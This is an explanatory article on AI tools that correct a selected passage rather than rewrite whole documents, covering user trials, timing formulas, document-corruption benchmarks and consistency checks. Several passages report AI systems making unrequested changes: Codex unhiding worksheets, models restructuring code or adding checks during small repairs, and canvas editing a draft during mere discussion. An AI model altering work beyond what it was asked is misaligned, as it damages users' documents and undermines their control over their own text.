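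Programmers have a better tool for this kind of check, the diff, which marks what an edit removed and added. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "reviewable diffs" that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can edit or discard. Marked changes are just as useful in prose, because a reader can easily miss one altered figure in a long paragraph, particularly if the paragraph still reads smoothly.

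Undo and stored versions let people reverse a change if they notice a problem after accepting it. OpenAI says users can undo or redo recent AI edits in ChatGPT's writing blocks. Copilot Pages keeps earlier versions of the whole page, which users can step through with arrow buttons and restore, according to Microsoft. When Microsoft announced this feature for the 365 version, it said people could now edit "without fear of losing key information or context".

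Undo is enough if the person spots the mistake at once. Stored versions are better for a mistake found twenty edits later, but restoring the old page also discards the good edits made since. The person has to either redo those edits or copy only the lost passage from the old version. Neither feature helps someone who never notices that text is missing.

### Asking for more than a click

Most of these designs try to reduce the person's work, but Arnold and Kim argue that this can go too far. They cite research linking unthinking use of AI help to overconfidence, errors and skills that stop developing, and they propose tools that can't finish the job unless the person stays involved. They accept that such tools will be slower at producing plausible text.

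To compare designs, they suggest an "amplification ratio":

amplification ratio = H(system's output) / H(user's input)

H is entropy, the average amount of information something carries, measured in bits. If the possible inputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. Asking a chatbot for a complete essay has a high ratio because a short prompt produces a long text. Clicking to accept a grammar suggestion also has a high ratio.

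Suppose that a replacement sentence carries 40 bits, and ignore the information in the mark itself. The figures are invented.

| What the person does | Input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects one proposal, each half the time | 1 bit | 40 |
| Accepts or rejects one proposal, accepting nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 85 |
| Chooses among three equally likely options | 1.58 bits | 25 |
| Types an opening word worth 8 bits, then chooses among three | 9.58 bits | 4 |

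The second row shows why the idea is useful. As accepting becomes a habit, each click carries less information, so the ratio rises even though the buttons haven't changed. A person who always clicks accept contributes no information, so the ratio is infinite.

However, the ratio measures how much the person determines the result, not how much thought they put into it. A person who chooses among three options at random supplies the full 1.58 bits, while a careful editor who accepts most proposals because they are good supplies less. Typing the whole correction by hand would bring the ratio down to about one, but it would also make the tool unnecessary.

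Arnold and Kim built two prototypes with low ratios. One turns the chatbot's reply into an empty text box with predictive-text buttons like those on a phone. The user asks for a revision and then writes the reply by tapping the suggested phrases or typing something else. In their example, the editor taps through the book's title and author, which saves typing. The editor then sees the three exaggerated suggestions and stops, realises that the request for a more "engaging" text caused them, and reads the rest of the article before typing "a structured".

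The other prototype highlights places where an edit might serve the user's goal and shows a hint when the user hovers over a word, but it never changes the document itself. In the example, the word "and" is highlighted and the hint is "is". The hint helps the editor see that the phrase after "and" is poorly connected to the rest of the sentence, but the editor rewrites the phrase with a different verb, "describes".

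For the barrier summary, the predictive-text design would make the person choose the figure as the sentence is written. After "takes", the buttons might offer "thirty", "eighteen" and "about". These options show that the figure is in doubt, which a finished sentence can hide. But a person who hasn't checked the report could easily tap the wrong figure.

Arnold and Kim recognise that people could tap through the suggestions without thinking. They have tested the prototypes only informally, on themselves and a few others, and found both useful for trimming and clarifying sentences but not for larger revisions. Their case is plausible, especially for text where a mistake would have serious consequences, but it needs a proper trial. For routine wording, many people would probably find the extra steps irritating and switch to a tool with an accept button.

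### ChatGPT from canvas to Pages

OpenAI has changed its mind several times about where people should do this kind of editing. Canvas, the editing window it launched in October 2024, used a model trained to make targeted edits when the user selected text and to favour rewrites otherwise. OpenAI reported that in its own tests the trained model was 18% better at targeted edits than the same model given only written instructions. Canvas also had shortcuts for common requests, such as changing the length or reading level, and a back button that restored earlier versions.

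On 28 May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, which were its newer models at the time. Paid users could keep it for a limited time by choosing older models. OpenAI replaced canvas with writing blocks, which place the draft inside the conversation. Users can still select text for ChatGPT to revise, and they can also edit a block directly or ask for a revision of the entire draft. On 8 June, OpenAI added a full-screen view for longer documents.

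Many of the complaints that followed were about where the draft was kept. In *Canvas again*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a screenwriter explained that canvas had held the accepted text while the chat held ideas and rejected versions. Writing blocks mixed the two. A block scrolled out of sight as the conversation continued, and each revision could add another complete copy. The screenwriter also asked for precise local changes that don't regenerate the entire document. Another post, *Why remove Canvas instead of adding full screen mode to it?*, regretted the loss of version history and comments. People who post such requests are not typical users, but the problem they describe is real, because anyone correcting a text needs to know which copy is current.

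The screenwriter also admitted that canvas had sometimes edited the document during what was only a discussion of a possible change. A chat message leaves it unclear whether the person wants an edit. A separate edit command, or a proposed edit that the person has to accept, would make this clear.

OpenAI replied in the thread that it had no timeline for a successor to canvas. It has since released two more editing tools. ChatGPT for Word, launched on 17 September 2026, can revise selected text from a sidebar in Microsoft Word. Pages followed on 29 September as part of Space, a shared workspace for documents and files. OpenAI says people can edit a Page themselves, ask ChatGPT to revise it, or leave comments for each other. Pages brings back the separate, lasting document that the forum users had missed.

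At first, Space was open only to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users. By 24 November it had reached the cheaper Plus plan, according to Barlow's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs* (2026). Barlow liked Space but still had to go back to the chat to make a presentation.

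## Does it save time and give better text?

Regenerating a span probably saves time when a passage needs real rewording, but probably wastes time when only one word or figure is wrong. Few trials have tested the method directly. The closest is Xie and colleagues' 2023 trial of REVISE, which compared editing with suggestions to editing by hand.

### REVISE's trial with people

The team collected 120 documents (news, conversations and blogs) and had a standard summarisation model draft a summary of each. For each draft, one annotator edited it with REVISE's suggestions and another edited it by hand, both until they were satisfied. A third rated the draft and both edited versions from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The three annotators rotated roles, so each did 40 documents in each role.

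| Summary | Average time | Mean rating | Accepted as it stood | Accepted with edits | Rejected | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | – | 3.99 | 6.7% | 45.0% | 48.3% | 0.12 |
| Edited by hand | 903.0 s | 4.61 | 30.8% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 0.04 |
| Edited with suggestions | 645.5 s | 5.52 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 4.2% | 0.03 |

Editors with suggestions finished 29% sooner. They requested suggestions 2.2 times per document on average, saw three options each time, and waited 4.1 seconds per request. The times in the table include this wait, which added about nine seconds per document.

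The judges also preferred the summaries edited with suggestions, rejecting only 5 of them, compared with 38 of the 120 edited by hand. Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad summaries, since the spread of the ratings halved, from 1.73 points to 0.84.

The last column shows that the tool helped less with hallucinations, which are content the model made up. The rate fell from 0.12 in the drafts to 0.04 when people edited by hand, and to 0.03 when they edited with suggestions. If the rate is the share of summaries with made-up content, about 14 drafts had some, compared with 5 hand-edited summaries and 4 edited with suggestions. A difference of one summary is too small to show that the suggestions reduced hallucinations. Nearly all the factual gain came from having a person read the draft, and the suggestions mostly improved the writing.

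The time saving is also suspiciously large. Editors saved 257.5 seconds per document with 2.2 requests, or nearly two minutes per request, which is a long time for rewording part of a summary. Some of the saving may have come from editors being satisfied sooner, and so stopping sooner, when the model had supplied fluent text. If so, the ratings suggest that stopping sooner did no harm.

The hand-edited summaries may have been a weak baseline, since the annotators rejected almost a third of the texts that a colleague had considered finished. Perhaps they disagreed about what makes a good summary, or some of the hand editing was careless. With only three annotators, one person's habits could shift the averages a lot. The annotators never judged a document they had edited, but each had used REVISE on 40 others and might have recognised the tool's style.

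The choice of documents probably helped too. The team had trained REVISE's model on news summaries, and news was one of the three kinds of document in the trial. A blog post is also easier to summarise than a technical report.

The drafts came from a model that is now old. Current models write much better summaries, so an editor would have less to correct, but the time saved might not shrink in proportion. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) found that when over 30 professional translators worked from English into Czech, better translation systems led to fewer changes but not reliably to shorter editing times. People still have to read a good draft to check it. Newer models would also write better replacements, so today's saving could be larger or smaller than 29%.

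REVISE did better than the 16 people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed might have expected. After spending an hour summarising six texts by hand, most of them thought choosing among finished summaries would be much more efficient, though one admitted to being less "mentally invested" when choosing a summary than when writing one. They doubted interactive editing more than any other method, partly because every update would give them more text to read. But REVISE avoids those updates, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure time or quality.

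### Selecting a passage or describing it in a chat

*DirectGPT* (2023) compared a replica of ChatGPT with a tool in which people select part of a text and type an instruction, and the model rewrites only that part. Twelve people, who all had experience with programming and ChatGPT, used both to edit prose, code and images. Both ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A task took 56 seconds on average with selection and 1 minute 57 seconds in the chat. The gap was widest for prose, at 1 minute 18 seconds. These averages probably understate the difference, because each task had a three-minute limit, which participants reached in 35% of chat tasks and 8% of selection tasks. They also rated their results closer to the target with selection (4.84 out of 5) than in the chat (3.89).

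The chat was slower partly because people had to wait for the model to write the whole text again. They waited about 24 seconds per task in the chat and 9 seconds with selection. Excluding the waiting, they were still about twice as fast with selection (47 seconds compared with 93). They wrote about half as many prompts with selection, and they didn't have to describe where the passage was. They also had less to check. One participant called it "basically impossible" to verify that the chat had changed only the right thing.

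The tasks suited selection, however, because three of every four asked for local changes and the instructions showed people exactly which passages to change. For the remaining tasks, such as putting a whole extract into the future tense, every participant typed an instruction without selecting anything. The model was also weak by current standards and often misunderstood requests in the chat, so a better model would probably narrow the gap. The study did not test editing by hand, although many people could do one of the tasks, replacing five words with synonyms, just as quickly by typing.

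Later studies also found that working directly on the text works better than using a chatbot. In *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), 14 people lengthened and shortened text on a touchscreen by spreading or pinching their fingers. A task that required both took 56 seconds with gestures and 135 seconds with a chatbot.

The best recent comparison is in *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where 30 licensed English–Chinese translators worked with both the paper's own tool and GPT-5.3 in a chat. The translators took 33.8% less time with the tool and reported less mental effort. Their translations also scored higher on BLEU and on COMET, a measure trained on human judgements of quality. The tool makes separate suggestions for seven aspects of a translation, such as accuracy, terminology and style, and changes the current draft as little as it can. It also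 adapts to each translator's earlier edits, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from keeping the changes local.

Switching between a document and a chat may take up much of the time people spend writing with AI help. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people several versions of a writing assistant, all running on GPT-5.1. Writing took 46.4 minutes on average when people had to ask for help, and 31 to 33 minutes when suggestions appeared in the text automatically. People accepted only 19% to 28% of the suggestions, but they switched windows about half as often. This is only indirect evidence about correction, because the suggestions continued the text rather than replacing any of it.

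Being faster than a chat is a fairly weak test, though, if the person could make the change by hand. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) tested this with 18 people who had to reproduce a given program. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds when they could only manipulate things directly on the screen, and 7 minutes 11 seconds when they could also instruct a model. With only a model, GitHub Copilot, half of them never finished. The task was programming rather than prose, and a fixed target favours working by hand, but having a model available clearly doesn't guarantee that people save time.

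### Trials with professional translators

Translation researchers have compared interactive tools, most of them the left-to-right kind, with post-editing for much longer.

Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, recruited 32 professionals, half for French to English and half for English to German. Each person worked in both ways. The interactive method was slower in both groups:

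- French to English took 54.6 seconds per sentence, compared with 46.0 for post-editing (18.7% slower).
- English to German took 63.3 seconds, compared with 51.8 (22.1% slower).

Professional raters slightly preferred the interactive translations into English but saw no reliable difference in German. The translators all knew post-editing but had never used the interactive tool, and many thought with practice they would have caught up.

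A field trial from the same year was more favourable. Sanchis Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing in practice*, studied nine professionals and found that the interactive method could match post-editing for total time while needing fewer keystrokes. Saving keystrokes evidently doesn't guarantee saving time, presumably because people use the time saved on typing to read suggestions.

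These tools used an older kind of translation system. Knowles (2019), in *Interactive and Adaptive Neural Machine Translation*, tested a neural system with eight English-to-Spanish translators. The analysis excluded one translator, who ignored the suggestions after the first interactive session. The other seven averaged 4.56 seconds per source token with suggestions and 4.79 with post-editing, so suggestions took 5% less time. Four of the seven were faster with suggestions.

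Even this small gain is doubtful. One translator was very slow at post-editing, partly because of trouble pasting Spanish quotation marks. Without that person, the average of the individual times is about 4.4 seconds with the interactive method and 4.0 with post-editing, so the interactive method is slower. Everyone also did the post-editing first, so they had more practice when they used the interactive method. Overall quality was almost the same. The interactive translations had fewer errors of meaning (4.7 per 1,000 source tokens, compared with 8.1) but more errors of fluency (6.2 compared with 2.1).

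Two other trials reported clearer savings. In *Synslator* (2023), ten experienced Chinese–English translators worked on 213,976 words over three weeks. The group with interactive suggestions was 13% more efficient than the group that post-edited, but the groups were so small that a couple of fast translators could explain the difference. *IntelliCAT* (2021) tested nine people, who took 556 seconds with its tool and 688 seconds with plain post-editing, or 19% less time. The tool also estimated where the translation was wrong and showed which words in the two languages matched, so the savings can't all be credited to the suggestions.

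The results range from 22% slower to 19% faster. Better models may explain some of the improvement since 2014, but the trials also differ in their tools and designs. Professional translators are hard to speed up because they usually know what they want to write and can type it quickly. Someone who struggles to find the right wording should gain more.

### When is typing quicker?

A simple calculation shows when a tool should save time. Finding the fault takes equally long either way, so we can leave it out. Let

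- m be the time to mark the span and type any guidance
- w be the wait
- r be the time to read the options
- p be the chance that at least one option is usable
- f be the time to fix small problems in the chosen option
- h be the time to correct the fault by hand, including thinking of the wording

Suppose the person asks once, and types the correction if none of the options is usable. The average time with the tool is then

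m + w + r + p × f + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h, the time without the tool, when

m + w + r < p × (h − f)

The left side is the time the person always spends. The right side is the time saved by a usable option, multiplied by the chance of getting one.

The cases below are invented but reasonable. In each, the person types 40 words a minute, reads 240, and gets three options after four seconds. The chance of a usable option is 100% in the first row and 70% in the others.

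| Correction | m + w + r | h | f | p × (h − f) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eighteen months" to "thirty months" | 8.5 s | 4 s | 0 s | 4 s | −4.5 s |
| 25-word sentence, wording already known | 28 s | 40 s | 5 s | 24.5 s | −3.5 s |
| 25-word sentence that needs 30 s of thought | 28 s | 70 s | 5 s | 45.5 s | 17.5 s |
| 80-word paragraph that needs 60 s of thought | 69 s | 180 s | 15 s | 115.5 s | 46.5 s |

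For the barrier summary, typing is faster than using the tool, even though the tool never makes a mistake. Typing would still be faster if the tool responded instantly, because marking the words and reading the options take 4.5 seconds. The two middle rows differ only in how hard the sentence is to write, and the harder sentence turns a small loss of time into a useful saving. So the tool mainly saves time spent thinking, and someone who already knows the right words should usually just type them.

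Offering more options can take more time than it saves. In the second row, reading three 25-word options takes about 19 seconds. Reading one would take about 6 seconds, which would reduce the fixed time to 15 seconds. Even if the chance of a usable result fell to 50%, the person would now save 2.5 seconds on average. Three options are worth offering only if they differ enough to substantially raise the chance that one is usable.

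Slow responses matter more when people need them often. The tool that Green and colleagues built updated its suggestions as users typed, so users found it sluggish when a response took more than about 300 milliseconds. In the trial by Knowles, 99.1% of responses met that limit, but two of the eight translators still complained about speed. REVISE's 4.1 seconds would be far too slow for such a tool, but it is tolerable for two requests per document. In the third row of the table, the wait could grow to about 21 seconds before the saving disappeared. In the second row, the wait would have to be half a second or less for the person not to lose time.

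The formula also shows how unusual REVISE's result was. With the times for the 25-word sentence, a request would save two minutes only if correcting the passage by hand took about three and a half minutes. An editor might need that long to rethink a passage completely, but it seems too long for a typical correction.

Correcting passages one at a time also works badly when faults are spread over the whole text, because the person spends the fixed time on each one. Suppose ten sentences in a 300-word summary are clumsy, each like the one in the third row. Correcting them one at a time with the tool would take about 525 seconds. Full regeneration might take 95 seconds: 10 to type an instruction, 10 to wait and 75 to read the result. The person would then have to check the new summary against the source, but full regeneration would still be quicker if the check took less than about seven minutes.

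## What happens to the rest of the document?

Regenerating a whole document can change sentences that were already right. Regenerating only a span avoids that, but makes it more likely that a sentence outside the span will stay the same when it needed to change. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, call these two failures over-editing and under-editing.

### Why splicing protects the text outside the span

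Splicing leaves the rest of the document unchanged because the model writes only the replacement, and ordinary code inserts it between the prefix and the suffix. In the barrier summary, a poor replacement for "eighteen months" could itself be wrong, but it couldn't turn "March 2027" elsewhere in the text into "March 2028".

The rest of the document is guaranteed to stay unchanged only if the software has the right position for the edit. A selection in an editor gives that position. Some tools instead have the model quote the old text and write a new version, and the software then searches the document for the quotation. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this format with edits that were known to be correct, and 11 of 97 still went wrong. Each time, the quoted text occurred more than once and the software changed the first match. A long report could easily contain a phrase like "eighteen months"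 in two places.

When a model writes out the whole document again, nothing guarantees that the text outside the faulty passage will stay the same. Suppose that a model miscopies one token in every 100,000 and that its errors are independent (both assumptions are invented). A 4,000-token document then has a 96% chance of being copied without error in one rewrite, since 0.99999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. Over 20 rewrites, the chance falls to 45%.

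### What happens when models rewrite whole documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage that models really do. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, fiction, music notation and Python programming. Normally someone would have to write a correct version of every edited document to compare the model's version with. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that can be undone:

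1. The model receives a real document and an instruction. In one task, it splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and the reverse instruction, which is to merge them into one file in date order.
3. Software compares the result with the original. A perfect model would return the same content.
4. The next pair of instructions starts from whatever came back, so errors accumulate. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

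The comparison ignores harmless differences. Changing a recipe's 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. A score of 100 means that all the content was preserved.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
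| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were the best of the 19 models tested, and the average model lost about half of the content. Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens.

About 80% of the loss came from rare round trips that each lost at least 10 points, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Documents often came back almost perfect, and 62% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had no severe failure. Several clean edits in a row are therefore weak evidence about the next one, which is a problem for anyone who relies on spot checks. The best models also tended to alter content rather than delete it, and an altered figure is probably harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

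Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models could have run code to change one line and leave the others alone, but they wrote files out more often. They also had to process two to five times as much input, which may have distracted them.

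These results are weak evidence of how well span regeneration works, because the tasks transformed whole documents and nobody marked a span or checked the text between steps. In a breakdown of GPT 5.2's results by task type, local operations were easier than restructuring. In a May 2026 follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the Microsoft Research team called the benchmark a stress test and noted that commercial products can limit the damage with checks and specialised tools.

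Newer models have also replaced all of these. The final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so today's best models probably score well above 80.9. The study still supports splicing, in which the model never has to copy the document.

### Newer tests with smaller edits

In September 2026, Wu and Wu tested more recent systems, including OpenAI's Codex running a GPT-6 model, on 170 edits to office files. The 50 easiest tasks each called for a small change to one file, and Codex made the requested change every time. But in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible, an unrequested change that may be harmless.

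None of the three systems fully passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. This overstates how badly they did, because a single failed check failed the whole task and some checks may have rejected acceptable alternatives. The systems averaged between 44 and 51 points out of 100.

Models also over-edit when the original is nearly right. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined repairs to almost correct computer code by five leading models. When a model changed far more than necessary, it had usually restructured the code or added safety checks. A programmer might welcome such changes in a new program, but has to review them in a repair. Telling the models to preserve the original helped. In *HyperEdit*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce over-editing in a small model by concentrating its training on the parts of a text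 that an edit changes. Both methods make over-editing less likely but can't rule it out.

Few studies test edits confined to a selection, presumably because splicing preserves everything else by design. *PatchWrite* (2026) comes close. Its software limits each edit to a marked stretch of a research manuscript and keeps the edit only if it passes automatic checks. Across 24 short manuscripts with eight kinds of fault, it scored 1.00 for preserving the rest of the text, while the comparison method scored 0.00. A script rather than a model made the edits, so the result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show whether a model's replacements would be good.

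### When the rest of the text has to change

Suppose the reader of the barrier summary has replaced "eighteen months" with "thirty months". Work now ends in September 2029, but the next sentence still has the barrier ready before the winter of 2028. That sentence was wrong before the correction too, but it agreed with the first one, and now the two contradict each other.

A display of changes won't help here, because it marks only what the edit altered, and the problem is in a sentence that stayed the same. The reader has to notice that the correction also requires a change to the second sentence.

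Other parts of a longer summary could depend on the duration in less obvious ways. The examples below, apart from the first, are invented.

| Kind of dependence | Text elsewhere | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "The barrier will therefore be ready before the winter of 2028." | The conclusion no longer follows. |
| Total | "At £200,000 a month, running the site will cost £3.6 million." | The total should be £6 million. |
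| Cross-reference | "The eighteen-month plan above assumes normal weather." | The text above has no such plan. |
| Defined term | "Lorries may not use the bridge during the Works Period." | The wording is still right, but the ban lasts a year longer. |
| Description | "This is a fairly short project." | The description is now doubtful. |
| Tone | "Residents will be delighted at how soon it is all over." | The cheerfulness is out of place. |

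Searching for "eighteen" would find only the cross-reference. The defined term is a special case, because a writer who defines the Works Period once and uses the term everywhere has only one date to correct. But someone who changes the definition may not realise that this also makes the lorry ban a year longer.

Wu and Wu found similar failures in practice. In one file, a new rule counted flights as delayed if they were at least 15 minutes late, but the edited summary still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. Another edit changed a payment deadline correctly but dropped from the same sentence the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

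The best evidence on knock-on changes comes from *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), which tests whether models can make them throughout a research paper. The papers are synthetic, so Kruthof could record exactly which sentences depend on which facts. In one, an edit changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. The paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling", so those descriptions have to change too.

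The average edit required changes to about 16 other sentences. Roughly two-thirds of them repeated the number, and the models updated nearly all of these. The five systems made between 15% and 70% of the necessary changes in the hard cases, which expressed the fact in other words. A version of Claude Opus did best, but asking it to plan its changes first lowered its score from 70% to 56%. Kruthof suggests the plan may have left out some sentences or made the model too cautious.

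Even a 70% success rate on each hard sentence is not much use to someone who wants a consistent document. A typical paper had four hard sentences. If the model's successes were independent, it would get all four right only about a quarter of the time (0.705⁴ ≈ 0.25).

Unlike a span tool, these models were free to change the whole paper. Kruthof also ran a simple program that works roughly like a span tool, changing only the direct targets of each edit and copying everything else. It made only 4% of the necessary changes elsewhere, while plain find-and-replace made 75%.

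How often a correction affects the rest of the document depends on the kind of text. Kruthof had a model search 199 recent papers on language technology for descriptions that depend on a number, such as "large-scale", and it found them in 37% of the papers. Summaries, budgets and contracts presumably also contain many statements that depend on others, but a collection of unrelated tips would have few.

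### Selecting more text

The simplest remedy is to mark both sentences of the barrier summary, at the price of locality for the second one.

Selecting the dependent text along with the fault works well when the two are adjacent. But a span is continuous, so if the dependent sentence is five pages away, the selection has to include everything in between, which is close to regenerating the whole document. Correcting the distant sentence as a second span is usually better because it leaves the intervening pages unchanged.

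In both cases, the person has to find the dependent sentence. A model that can decline a request, as in the Zed editor, might point it out, but people shouldn't count on that.

### A consistency pass

Software can help find passages that no longer fit after a correction. In this consistency pass, it proposes further edits, which the person approves or rejects. Text outside the corrected passage then changes only where the person approves an edit.

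Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system from Microsoft that could support such a pass. It works in four steps:

1. Before any edits, a model maps the document. It records which parts refer to each other by name, which parts make no sense without an earlier part, and which merely share a topic.
2. When someone requests an edit, the software collects the target, the passages it relies on and the passages that rely on it. It gives priority to references by name and stops at a fixed limit, so a long document costs little more to edit than a short one.
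3. The model makes the edit with these passages in view.
4. The software checks that references still lead somewhere. It also flags passages that may need review because a term has changed or because two related parts have drifted apart in meaning.

The researchers compared this method with giving the model the entire document and letting it change only the target section. Averaged over six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, the consistency score was 57% with the entire document and 76% with this method. Evidently a model can see the whole document and still make an edit that is inconsistent with the rest. The map is rather coarse, though, because its smallest unit of prose is a paragraph. If the two sentences of the barrier summary were in one paragraph, the map would show no link between them.

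A pass can also start from the source. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) deals with summaries whose source has changed. A small model scores how likely each token of the summary is to need repair, the software masks the doubtful stretches, and a diffusion model refills only those. This approach suits the barrier summary better, because the report doesn't support "before the winter of 2028" whether or not anyone has corrected the first sentence. But it can't help where there is no source, and it automates both the search and the repair. A safer tool would use only the scores and let the person decide what to change.

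If correcting a single number affects 16 sentences and the person spends five seconds approving each one, the review takes 80 seconds. That is much faster than finding the sentences by hand, but it could easily use up the time the tool saved on the original correction.

Some designers therefore let the software make certain changes on its own. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a chat with a document that the user and an AI agent can edit at the same time. If the user renames someone in the text, the agent updates the other mentions. Names are a sensible place to start because the change is nearly mechanical. Deciding what to do about "before the winter of 2028" takes a calculation and some judgement, and a wrong guess would damage text that the user may not be looking at.

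CoWriter also has a reviewer agent, which reads the document and the user's stated goal but not the conversation. It can check the sources, and it gives the main agent a list of problems and suggested fixes to raise with the user. Because the reviewer has no memory of the edit, it seems well placed to notice sentences that contradict each other. In a trial, 14 people wrote blog posts with both CoWriter and an ordinary chat and canvas, and they felt more engaged when using CoWriter. But the trial compared the two systems as a whole, so it doesn't show how reliably the agent updates the rest of the document after an edit.

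### Editing the outline instead

Another remedy is to keep a record of what the text is supposed to say and make corrections there. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that stores a document as a tree. The upper levels hold outlines, and the lowest level usually holds the finished text. A user can change an outline and ask the assistant to update the text below it, or change the text and have a model rewrite the outline to match. The user sees the old version beside the proposed changes before accepting them.

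For the barrier summary, the outline might read "start March 2027, duration eighteen months, ready September 2028". The ready date still depends on the duration, but the outline puts them side by side, so someone who corrects the duration can hardly miss the date. The assistant can then propose new wording for both sentences. The drawback is that it may reword any sentence under the changed outline, though text in other branches can stay as it is.

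Twelve students edited a 4,000-word article with TreeWriter and another with Google Docs and its Gemini assistant. On a seven-point scale, they rated TreeWriter higher for carrying a change through the document (5.5 compared with 4.58) and for control over edits (5.0 compared with 3.75). These differences are only suggestive because the sample was so small, and the ratings don't measure whether the finished articles were more consistent. Some participants found the tree too complicated for short documents, but it could be worth using for a long report that several people will revise for months.

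Like any consistency pass that asks for approval, TreeWriter protects the document only if people read the changes it proposes. Many participants reported that they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the changes were highlighted.

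## Can people find the passages that need correcting?

A span tool repairs only what someone marks. The reader of the barrier summary found "eighteen months" by comparing the summary with the report. A reader who skipped the comparison would have had little reason to question it, because the sentence reads well and agrees with the next one. If that reader didn't mark it, the error would have remained, however good the tool's replacements were.

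### How many errors are left?

A small model shows how much detection matters. Suppose that a draft contains E errors, and let

- d be the detection rate, the share of errors that the person notices and marks
- f be the repair rate, the share of marked errors that the replacement fixes
- g be the average number of new errors that each replacement brings in

The number of errors in the finished text is then

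E(1 − d) + Ed(1 − f) + Edg

The first term counts errors that nobody marked, the second counts marked errors that the replacement didn't fix, and the third counts new errors. With 10 errors, d = 0.6, f = 0.9 and g = 0.05 (all invented), the terms are 4, 0.6 and 0.3, so 4.9 errors remain.

| Situation | d | f | g | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| Perfect replacements | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
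| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.35 |

Collecting the terms gives E × [1 − d(f − g)], so the share of errors removed is the detection rate times the net repair rate, f − g. In the example, net repair is already 0.85 and can't exceed 1. Detection has much more room to improve, so a better reader helps more here than a better model.

At the same rates, a second reader would also help, cutting the remaining 4.9 errors to 2.4, almost as good as raising d to 0.9. But this assumes the second reader has a 60% chance of catching each error the first one missed, and those errors are probably harder to find.

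The formula also leaves out marks on passages that were fine. Each unnecessary mark causes another replacement, which could introduce an error, so ten would add half an error on average.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The most useful estimates of d come from trials in which researchers plant errors, because they then know which errors there were to find. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers, a wrong name and a missing negation, in social media posts and medical abstracts machine-translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four professional translators then corrected the translations.

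Six of the translators worked without any aid and corrected 44% of the planted errors. All six corrected an added passage, but only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers, and none corrected any of three wrong acronyms. Half left uncorrected a sentence that reported significant differences where the original reported none.

The 44% includes only errors that the translators both noticed and fixed. But a professional who notices a missing "no" can easily put it back, so the translators presumably didn't notice most of the other 56%. At d = 0.44, the formula gives 6.3 remaining errors out of 10.

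These people were experienced and had the original text beside the translation. Editors in REVISE's trial did better with made-up content, cutting its rate by at least two-thirds, but they worked on short summaries.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they miss errors. The researchers had 77 people from two universities solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll and paste, and the researchers compared these records with how much of the misinformation ended up in each person's work.

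People who let more misinformation through tended to start without reading the task, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. They also tended to hesitate over an answer, ask the chatbot a follow-up question and then accept the misinformation anyway, so asking the same model to confirm its claim is evidently a poor check. People who let less through read the task carefully and often edited text after pasting it.

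These are correlations, so forcing people to read the task first might not make them more careful. The time limits also meant that participants needed the chatbot's help to finish, though many people use these tools because they are short of time.

### Why do people miss errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

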